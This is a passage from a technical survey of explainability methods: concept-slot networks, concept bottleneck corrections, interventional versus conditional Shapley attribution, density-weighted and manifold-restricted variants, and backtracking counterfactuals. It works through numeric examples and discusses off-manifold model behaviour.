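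### CCW-Net

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) edit concepts inside a network, so nobody has to draw or write a counterfactual input. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) converts an existing network's internal features into one vector, or slot, for each concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears. A final component, the output head, calculates the output from the slots alone.

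In the aircraft task, the network gives pitch and roll commands to a simulated aircraft that is following another. The four concepts are lead pursuit (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft), lag pursuit (it points behind), climb and dive. Every sample has either lead or lag, and either climb or dive, so exactly two concepts are active and only four of the 16 on-off combinations occur. Training still scores the head with only one slot on, and with none.

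Let $h(\mathbf 0)$ be the head's output with every slot at zero, and let $\Delta_j$ be the change when slot $j$ alone is switched on. CCW-Net adds three main penalties, called alignment losses, to its usual training:

- The sufficiency loss penalises any difference between the expert's action and $h(\mathbf 0)+\sum_{\text{active}}\Delta_j$.
- The independence loss penalises any difference between the total change from zero, $h(M)-h(\mathbf 0)$, and $\sum_j\Delta_j$, where $M$ contains all the slots of a real sample.
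- The necessity loss replaces the slot of an inactive concept with an artificial active one and penalises any change in the output.

The first two make the head approximately additive. The additive regression used the same assumption to fill the cell of indoor photos with hats, but here training imposes it on the model. The head no longer extrapolates when a single slot is on, though what it has learned there comes from the assumption and not from flight data.

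Additivity also leaves open how much each concept contributes. Suppose the expert's pitch commands are 0.6 for lead and climb, −0.2 for lead and dive, 0.5 for lag and climb, and −0.3 for lag and dive. If each active concept always produced the same vector and $h(\mathbf 0)$ were 0, both of these heads would satisfy the sufficiency and independence losses perfectly:

| | Lead alone | Lag alone | Climb alone | Dive alone |
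|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

Lead pursuit accounts for a third of the command for lead and climb in one head and five sixths in the other. Rountree and colleagues recognise that sufficiency constrains only the sum, so they add an optional presence loss that penalises any active concept contributing less than an equal share. This loss would penalise both heads in the table, but the researchers chose the equal share themselves and did not derive it from facts about flying.

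In a sample with lead pursuit and climb, the necessity loss switches on lag pursuit without switching off lead. This combination is stranger because it describes the nose as pointing both ahead of the other aircraft and behind it. The output should stay the same. A head that only added up contributions could do this only if the artificial lag slot contributed nothing, but a real one must contribute when the aircraft is in lag pursuit. The head therefore has to ignore lag when lead is present, treat the artificial slot differently from real ones, or satisfy the losses only partly.

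### Overlap in CCW-Net

In their appendices, Rountree and colleagues assume positivity for the artificial slots, meaning that for every input the possible slot vectors cover the region around the observed ones. But their encoder converts each flight state into one fixed set of slots. A state with the nose ahead of the other aircraft never produces an active lag slot, so the generative model that supplies an active lag slot for that state has to extrapolate from other states.

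They do not apply this condition to vectors with one or no active slots, because the zero reference is "defined by the architecture". They prove that a zero slot adds no value to the output and that $h(\mathbf 0)$ is a constant. This makes zero a well-defined starting point, but it doesn't establish what the head should output for lead pursuit with neither climb nor dive. They also show that a zero slot still receives some of the attention weight the head uses to combine the slots. For instance, if the two active slots have an attention score of 1 before normalisation and the inactive ones have 0, zeroing the climb slot raises the weight of the lead slot from 0.37 to 0.48.

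The evaluation stays closer to the data. It matches test inputs that differ in one exchange, such as climb for dive, and uses only exchanges with at least 100 inputs on each side. It then mixes slots from the matched inputs, always exchanging the climb and dive slots together, so every mixture has a combination of labels that occurs in the data. If no similar input exists, it uses the nearest one, which may be a poor match.

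The table shows the average percentage of the effect that passes through active concepts, with 95 per cent intervals over ten seeds. CW-Net is an earlier design that represents each concept by a single number.

| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without alignment losses | CW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5 ± 2.2 | 88.1 ± 4.3 | 50.0 ± 6.2 |
| Car racing | 89.8 ± 2.5 | 87.5 ± 4.9 | 33.1 ± 1.6 |

Most of the advantage over CW-Net remains without the alignment losses, so that part comes from the architecture. In the aircraft task, the share measures how far each slot moves the output when some other concept changes, not the effect of switching a concept on. When climb becomes dive, for example, the calculation compares the lead and lag slots and leaves out the climb and dive slots. A high share shows that inactive slots have little influence, but it would also be high if the lead slot carried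 information about climbing.

Rountree and colleagues also added a placebo concept, which should have no influence on the output. In the aircraft task, the alignment losses reduced the placebo's share of the effect from 98.2 per cent to 28.2 per cent. In a larger version of the network with the alignment losses, its share was 36.2 per cent. These measurements may be accurate, because the encoder can put flight information into any slot and the head may depend on the placebo slot. An explanation that uses the slot's name would then be misleading.

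### Corrections that spread to related concepts

A concept bottleneck model, introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), predicts concepts from an input and then predicts the label from those concepts. A person can correct a wrong concept and see how the label changes. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, point out that the usual correction overwrites one concept and leaves the rest unchanged. This may produce a combination absent from the label predictor's training data, such as a bird with a yellow breast but no yellow on its underparts.

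*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) addresses this by modelling the concepts jointly with a multivariate normal distribution. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the log-odds of two concepts with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, correcting the first to $z_1$ moves the expected value of the second to

$$\mu_2+\rho\,(z_1-\mu_1)$$

Suppose the model assigns yellow breast and yellow underparts a probability of 27 per cent each, or log-odds of −1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Correcting the breast probability to 95 per cent raises its log-odds to 2.94. The log-odds for the underparts then rise to 2.16, or about 90 per cent, so the corrected list again describes a familiar kind of bird.

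*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the adjustment to extra variables that hold information missing from the concept list. It also trains the model to predict the right label after someone has corrected all the concepts. This makes corrections familiar to the model, but the corrected values come from real examples, so the training doesn't cover concept combinations that are missing from the data.

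Spreading a correction does not always help. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests several models on synthetic images of robots. One of them, ECBM, jointly models the dependence between inputs, concepts and labels. The table shows the paper's results for accuracy before and after a perfect correction of at most one concept per robot.

| Model | No correction | At most one correction |
|---|---|---|
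| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| Concept embedding model, with a vector for each concept | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| ECBM | 86.9% | 83.4% |

ECBM starts with the highest accuracy and is the only one of the three that gets worse, possibly because a correct change to one concept causes wrong changes to others. The result comes from a single benchmark with four seeds per model, so it doesn't show that dependence-aware methods fail in general. Chen and Zhao pass corrections along a causal graph. They report a small advantage over five other models on most datasets under ordinary conditions, and a much larger one when test images differ from training images.

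These experiments measure accuracy, and a correction that improves accuracy may be a poor way to measure a concept's effect. In the two-rule example, the methods give different answers about the same data:

| Method | Result for $A$ | Result for $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Switch one concept in a model that outputs $A$ | 1 | 0 |
| Switch one concept in a model that outputs $B$ | 0 | 1 |
| Remove one concept and retrain | 0 | 0 |
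| Switch one concept and let the other follow | 1 | 1 |

The two models can be told apart only by switching a single concept, which requires an unfamiliar combination. Adding a causal graph to the last method limits which other concepts change. If smoking causes cancer, intervening on smoking changes the probability of cancer, but intervening on cancer does not change smoking. A normal distribution would instead update each concept whenever the other changes. Even with the right graph, the result combines the model's response to a concept with that concept's influence on other concepts.

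### Whether the retrained model is the right one to explain

The common objection to this retraining is that the resulting explanations describe a different model. Hase and colleagues raise this objection against EVAL-X, which trains a separate model on altered inputs just to evaluate explanations. They defend their own method on the grounds that the model trained with Counterfactual Training also performs the task. If a developer deploys that model, its effects are the ones that matter to users, even if another model would have behaved differently.

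The reply is convincing when the developer controls the training and can accept its drawbacks. Counterfactual Training reduces accuracy only slightly, but CCW-Net can reduce it more. In the results table, the car-racing CCW-Net has a mean squared error of 0.042 in imitating the expert, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both could complete the task. Using 16 numbers per concept instead of one reduces CCW-Net's error to 0.003, but its active concepts then account for only 72 per cent of the effect.

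The reply does not help someone who wants to know why an existing model rejected an applicant last year. It also does not help if CCW-Net only explains a policy that still flies the aircraft. Two models can give similar outputs on familiar inputs and still use concepts differently, as the bracket networks showed.

Even for a deployed model, the measured effect may reflect a choice the developer made during training. In the two-rule example, a developer could add inputs with only $A$ and label them 1, and inputs with only $B$ and label them 0. The effect of $A$ would then be 1, and users could rely on it. If the developer knows the correct labels, adding these inputs improves the training. For example, a string of brackets in the wrong order is wrong regardless of the network's output, so adding such strings would teach the network the intended rule. But if nobody knows the right label for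 the missing combination, the explanation would only reflect the developer's guess.

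## Arguments over what off-manifold behaviour means

An auditor who cannot retrain a model has to work with the scores it already gives, including those for inputs unlike anything in its training data. Researchers disagree about whether the scores for these inputs are evidence of a concept's effect. The debate has mostly been about Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. SHAP applies this method to a model by taking the difference between the output for one input and the average output, and dividing it among the input's features. No generator is involved, so the dispute is about the model alone.

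To calculate the values, a researcher starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. She then averages over every possible order. With $n$ features, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. A model cannot run on part of an input, so the researcher has to fill in the rest, and there are two main ways to do it:

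- Interventional attribution fills in the unknown features from randomly chosen examples, whatever the known features are: $v(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$.
- Conditional attribution uses only examples that agree with the known features: $v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

The first way can produce absurd inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person with the marital status "never married" may be given the relationship "husband". When done exactly, the second way uses only combinations that occur.

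### The model as a function defined everywhere

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. The attributes may cause one another in complicated ways, but the program's output depends only on the numbers, and anyone can enter any numbers. On this view, the model's score for a form that lists someone as both "never married" and "husband" is as much a fact about the model as any other score.

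Their main argument against conditioning uses an example with two yes-or-no features that always agree in the data, each being 1 half the time. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, the rule "output $A$" from the simulations, so it ignores the second feature. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| Features known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
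|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under intervention, setting the second feature never changes the expected output, so it gets no credit and the first feature gets all 0.5. Under conditioning, if we learn that the second feature is 1, we know that the first is 1 too. The second feature therefore gets 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Its average is 0.25, which is half the total credit, even though the model does not use it.

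This can happen even when the features are not perfectly correlated. For example, a linear model might have coefficients of 0 and 3 on two normally distributed features with a mean of 0 and a correlation of 0.8. For an input where both features equal 1, intervention gives them credits of 0 and 3, while conditioning gives them 1.2 and 1.8.

Janzing and colleagues' separation of attributes from entries is easy to accept for a form, where every field is an input. It is less straightforward for a photo, because an image classifier has no input for "eyeglasses". The researcher has to choose particular pixels, and the classifier scores those pixels. How far the score also reflects the effect of eyeglasses depends on the generator.

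### Staying near the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) take the opposite side in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They object most directly that interventional attribution evaluates a model where it is "untrained and potentially wildly misbehaved". They also argue that many functions agree on all real data, yet interventional attribution explains them differently. They mention work by Chang and colleagues as an earlier attempt to explain image classifiers while respecting the data distribution.

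Janzing and colleagues' own example can show this. As in the email regression, adding any multiple of a term that is zero for every real input, here $x_2-x_1$, changes no real output:

$$f_k(x_1,x_2)=x_1+k\,(x_2-x_1)$$

The table gives the credits for the input (1, 1).

| $k$ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Interventional credit, first and second | Conditional credit, first and second |
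|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 5 | −4 | 5 | −2 and 2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In the last row, interventional attribution assigns −2 to the first feature and +2.5 to the second. Both numbers are correct for $f_5$, but they come entirely from its behaviour on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur as real inputs. All three models are identical on real inputs, so conditional attribution gives them the same explanation. It therefore cannot distinguish a model that uses only the first feature from one that uses only the second.

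Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage when the feature is gender. If other features determine a person's gender, a model can reconstruct it from them without using the gender field. Changing that field then has no effect, yet men and women receive the same scores as they would from a model that used it. In a test on census data, they compared two networks that gave the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. Interventional attribution gave sex no importance in the second network, while conditional attribution gave similar explanations for both. They also warn that developers can build models to behave differently on artificial queries than on ordinary inputs.

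The argument is strong if the question is whether a model treats groups differently. But a developer cannot learn from an explanation that attributes influence to gender whether deleting the gender field would help. In this case it would not, which only the interventional result shows.

Another experiment by Frye and colleagues uses generated data, so the features that make a point an outlier are known. The data has 10,000 points with 20 features each. In an ordinary point, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent of points that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual points, identified every outlier. Frye and colleagues counted an outlier's explanation as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest credits. Interventional attribution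 was wrong for a quarter of outliers when there was almost no noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional attribution was wrong far less often.

They trace the errors to uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold, but the forest may have been working correctly. Filling in an ordinary point's missing features from another example often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which produces an outlier that a detector should flag. The explanation goes wrong because it compares one outlier with an average over many artificial ones, which hides what is unusual about the first five features. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interventional attribution can be unhelpful, but weaker evidence that models are unreliable off the manifold.

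Conditioning is also closely related to retraining. Frye and colleagues prove that if a model predicts the true probability of each label, conditional attribution measures how well each feature predicts the label. They checked this on survey data about drug use, where ten yes-or-no features predict whether someone has taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and divided the accuracy among the features with the Shapley formula. The result agreed with the conditional explanation of a single forest trained on all ten. A conditional explanation of a model that predicts the true probabilities therefore contains nothing specific to that model, and anyone with the data could produce it without running the model.

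Part of the disagreement comes from calling off-manifold behaviour "ill-defined". A trained network gives a definite output for an off-manifold input, but the training data may not have determined that output, as the bracket networks showed. Janzing and colleagues are right about the trained function, but they do not show that its response to such inputs reflects anything the network learned about the concept.

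### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither interventional nor conditional attribution is right in general. Interventional attribution is true to the model because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional attribution is true to the data because it spreads credit among features that carry the same information.

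They illustrate the difference with the linear model $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ and the input (1, 1, 1), where every feature has a mean of 0. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and means $\mu_i$, the interventional credit is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, so the three features get 1, 2 and 3 whatever their correlations. If the features are independent, conditioning gives the same result. If the second and third have a correlation of $\rho$ and all features are normally distributed, their conditional credits work out at

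$$\phi_2=2+\tfrac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\tfrac{\rho}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 they get 2.4 and 2.6, and as the correlation approaches 1 they both approach 2.5.

Conditional attribution can credit a feature that the model never received as an input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but when they added it to the list of features to explain, conditional attribution gave it importance and gave the other four less than before. A feature's importance therefore depends partly on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect a model that relies on a sensitive attribute through proxies, although they acknowledge that an analyst could also find proxies by looking at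 correlations.

Their first application concerns a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of attribution, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

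This result was inevitable, because setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds of a logistic regression by exactly $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the interventional credit. Chen and colleagues say much the same in explaining the result, so the experiment illustrates the definition without testing it independently. Real applicants also cannot change one field at a time, since someone who earns more may also save more. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes such relations into account, so that income can also get credit for its indirect effects.

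In the second application, a biologist wants to learn which genes affect the response to a cancer drug, not about the model itself. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional attribution, because it also credited genes that the lasso had left out.

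An elastic net, a regression similar to the lasso that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, largely removed the need for conditioning. Interventional attribution recovered more of the true genes from the elastic net than from the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the matrices that conditional attribution required took six hours. A biologist can therefore get an explanation that is true to the data by changing the model instead of the attribution method.

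The CaCE and similar effects are "true to the model" because they measure how a particular classifier's score changes. Chen and colleagues consider this the right choice for most explanations of AI systems. But they used only linear models, which are the easiest case for their argument. A feature has the same effect everywhere in a linear model, so the model's behaviour on unfamiliar combinations follows from its behaviour on familiar ones. With a neural network, however, an explanation that is true to the model must also reflect whatever the network does where it had no training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could avoid the choice by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. The two attributions would then agree, and changing one factor would not produce an unrealistic input.

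### Weighting by how common an input is

Two methods try to keep the interventional idea while limiting the influence of inputs that rarely or never occur. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input. Their method, Joint Baseline Shapley (JBshap), fills in unknown features from a fixed baseline input $x'$:

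$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

Under this formula, the model's output for a combination barely affects $v(S)$ if the combination has almost no probability. Yeh and colleagues prove that it is the only formula that satisfies a list of conditions, including robustness. Robustness requires that if the difference between two models, multiplied by the density, is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, then their values of $v(S)$ differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, for example, the models' outputs may differ by up to 1 where the density is 0.01 and by up to 10 where it is 0.001.

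Like interventional attribution, conditional attribution fails this condition, even though it is meant to stay near the data. Conditioning on a rare feature value leaves only rare examples to average over, so the model's behaviour where data is sparse can determine the result. In Yeh and colleagues' census test, two networks agreed on more than 99 per cent of test points but responded differently to the sex feature off the manifold. Conditional attribution gave sex less than half as much importance in the second network as in the first, while JBshap gave it only slightly less.

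The price is that JBshap explains the product $f(x)p(x)$ instead of the model. A model that returns the same score for every input can still get nonzero credits, because the product varies with the density. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give a more striking example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal features and let $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$, which depends only on $x_1$. Multiplying by the density gives

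$$f(x)\,p(x)=e^{x_1^2/2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2}=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

The product depends only on $x_2$, so all the credit goes to the feature that the model ignores.

Yeh and colleagues' own test on photos supports the same conclusion. They removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how fast the output fell, using the area under the curve, where lower is better. JBshap did best for the product of output and density, with 0.207 against 0.27 for an interventional method. For the model's output alone, the interventional method did better, with 0.504 against 0.549. JBshap is therefore a poor choice for someone who only wants to know what changes the model's output.

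### Discarding inputs outside a region

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which intervenes as usual but then discards every input that falls outside a chosen region $\mathcal Z$:

$$v(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal Z\big]$$

The region might contain all inputs whose density exceeds some threshold, or it might be the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9 per cent of the data. In practice, a second model classifies inputs as inside or outside the region. Nothing the model being explained does outside the region can affect the explanation.

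Their main simulation has two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a target equal to the first feature. They compared the correct model with one that adds $5x_2$ to the output only outside the region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data. Both have a test error of zero. The change affects one real point in 1,000, but filling in one feature independently of the other puts about 16 per cent of the artificial points outside that region, if the region is exact. Interventional attribution is therefore much more sensitive to the change than the test error is.

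Taufiq and colleagues explained the output for 500 points. The table shows how often each method gave the second feature more credit than the first. RJBshap is a version of JBshap that averages over many baselines.

| Method | Correct model | Model changed outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | more than 10% |
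| RJBshap | about 20% | more than 10% |

They also measured the size of the errors against the interventional values of the correct model. When they changed the model, interventional attribution's errors grew, while ManifoldShap's stayed closer to zero than any other method's.

This measure of error assumes one side of the dispute, that behaviour outside the region does not matter. The changed model does respond to the second feature there, so Janzing and colleagues could say that interventional attribution reported the change correctly in the second column. The first column is more neutral, because the correct model ignores the second feature everywhere. ManifoldShap's 4 per cent error in that column comes from discarding inputs, and Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of error grows when the data occupy only a thin part of the space.

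When combinations are missing, ManifoldShap can lose its entire advantage over conditioning. In the example with two features that always agree, the region contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Setting the second feature to 1 produces (0, 1) and (1, 1), and ManifoldShap discards the first of these. This leaves exactly what conditioning would have used, so the feature the model ignores again gets half the credit. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an ignored feature gets no credit if the region is a box, meaning that no combination of the values it allows is missing. ManifoldShap is therefore a compromise for features that are strongly but imperfectly correlated, and it offers nothing beyond conditioning for features that always vary together.

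### Changing the background instead of the concept

All these methods hold some features fixed and vary others. A backtracking counterfactual instead describes how the world would have had to be for the concept to have a different value. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) gave what they describe as the first general formal account in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*. While an intervention overrides the mechanism that normally determines a concept and keeps the background conditions, backtracking keeps every mechanism and changes the background conditions as little as possible to give the concept its new value.

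Their numerical example has three variables:

$$X=U_X,\qquad Y=X+U_Y,\qquad Z=X+Y+U_Z$$

As an example, $X$ is a person's age, $Y$ is how grey their hair is and $Z$ is a classifier's "old" score, all in arbitrary units. The $U$ terms are background conditions, such as genes for early greying or the lighting in the photo. The observed values are $X=1$, $Y=2$ and $Z=2$, so the background conditions are 1, 1 and −1. What would the score have been if the greyness had been 3?

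| How greyness becomes 3 | Age | Score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the hair | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Backtracking through the genes only | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| Backtracking through age only | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Backtracking through both equally | 1.5 | 3.5 | +1.5 |

Backtracking has no unique answer until the researcher specifies which background conditions change most easily. von Kügelgen and colleagues specify this with a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds, centred on the actual one. If age and genes are equally easy to change, the last row is the most likely. If age is much harder to change, the backtracking answer approaches the intervention's answer.

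This approach is appealing for explanations because it leaves the mechanisms intact, so the alternative person stays close to the kind of person who appears in the data. Greyer hair comes with a somewhat older face instead of being painted onto a young one. However, this no longer isolates the effect of grey hair. In the third row, half the change in the score comes from age, which the total of 2 does not show.

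Some questions also have no backtracking answer. If a law makes two concepts always equal, no change in background conditions can make them differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a related limit, which is that backtracking answers cannot always reveal the causal structure. Three models can give identical answers to every backtracking question even though $X$ causes $Y$ in one, $Y$ causes $X$ in another, and a common background condition causes both in the third.

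They present backtracking as a complement to intervention, suited to diagnosing or contesting a decision. They prefer interventions for advice, because someone who has to earn $5,000 more to get a loan needs a prediction that accounts for how the extra income would affect their savings. They also cite psychological experiments in which people tended to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but mostly did not when asked about its effects. The question "how much does grey hair change the score?" is about an effect, so by that standard it calls for an intervention.

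In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) extend backtracking to models in which several background conditions could have produced the same observation. They introduce the basic idea with a factory where one stop signal has stopped two production lines. If someone overrides the signal on line A, line B remains stopped, but if line A is running because there was no stop signal, line B is running too.

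When the background is uncertain, the method moves the whole distribution of possible backgrounds to ones that produce the new value, minimising the average squared distance. Suppose the researcher knows only that greyness is 2, and thinks that the values for age and genes are equally likely to be (1, 1) or (0, 2). For a greyness of 3, the nearest backgrounds are (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 2.5). If the score is age plus greyness minus 1, it is equally likely to be 3.5 or 2.5. A second version of the method also requires the new background conditions to be independent of each other.

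Liu and colleagues describe their preference for the smallest move as a modelling choice. The smallest move also depends on units, since measuring age in months instead of years would change which background is nearest. They assume the researcher already knows the causal graph, the mechanisms and the distribution of background conditions, but researchers rarely know these for photos or emails.

### When deployment settles the question

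The objection that no real input triggers a model's off-manifold behaviour applies to the data available today, but a classifier may receive different inputs once it is in use. In the hiring example, the training data contained only women from women's colleges and men from other colleges, so a model that scores applicants by gender and one that scores them by college agree on every past applicant. If 3 per cent of next year's applicants are women from other colleges, the two models will disagree about all of them, and the off-manifold behaviour of whichever model is in use will determine their results. Interventional attribution, unlike conditional attribution on the old data, can distinguish the two models before those applicants arrive.

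ManifoldShap can accommodate this, because Taufiq and colleagues allow the region to be any set of inputs that matters to the user. An auditor could define it by the inputs she expects in deployment instead of those in the training data. If she expects all four combinations of gender and college, ManifoldShap discards none of them and gives the same result as interventional attribution. But she has to predict which combinations will occur.

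Whether a classifier's response to combinations that do not occur in nature matters depends on where the classifier is used. A camera trap in a rainforest will never photograph a polar bear, so the response to one has no practical consequences there. But a website where people upload illustrations may well receive a picture of a polar bear in a rainforest, or of a cat with elephant skin.

A contradictory combination, such as a completely bald head with blonde hair, cannot occur in deployment, so no decision can depend on it. Forms are a partial exception, because a clerk can enter "never married" in one field and "husband" in another by mistake. The model will then score a real record, and its developers have good reason to check what it does. But the score shows how the model handles a data-entry error, not the effect of being a husband on people who have never married, because nobody can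 be both.
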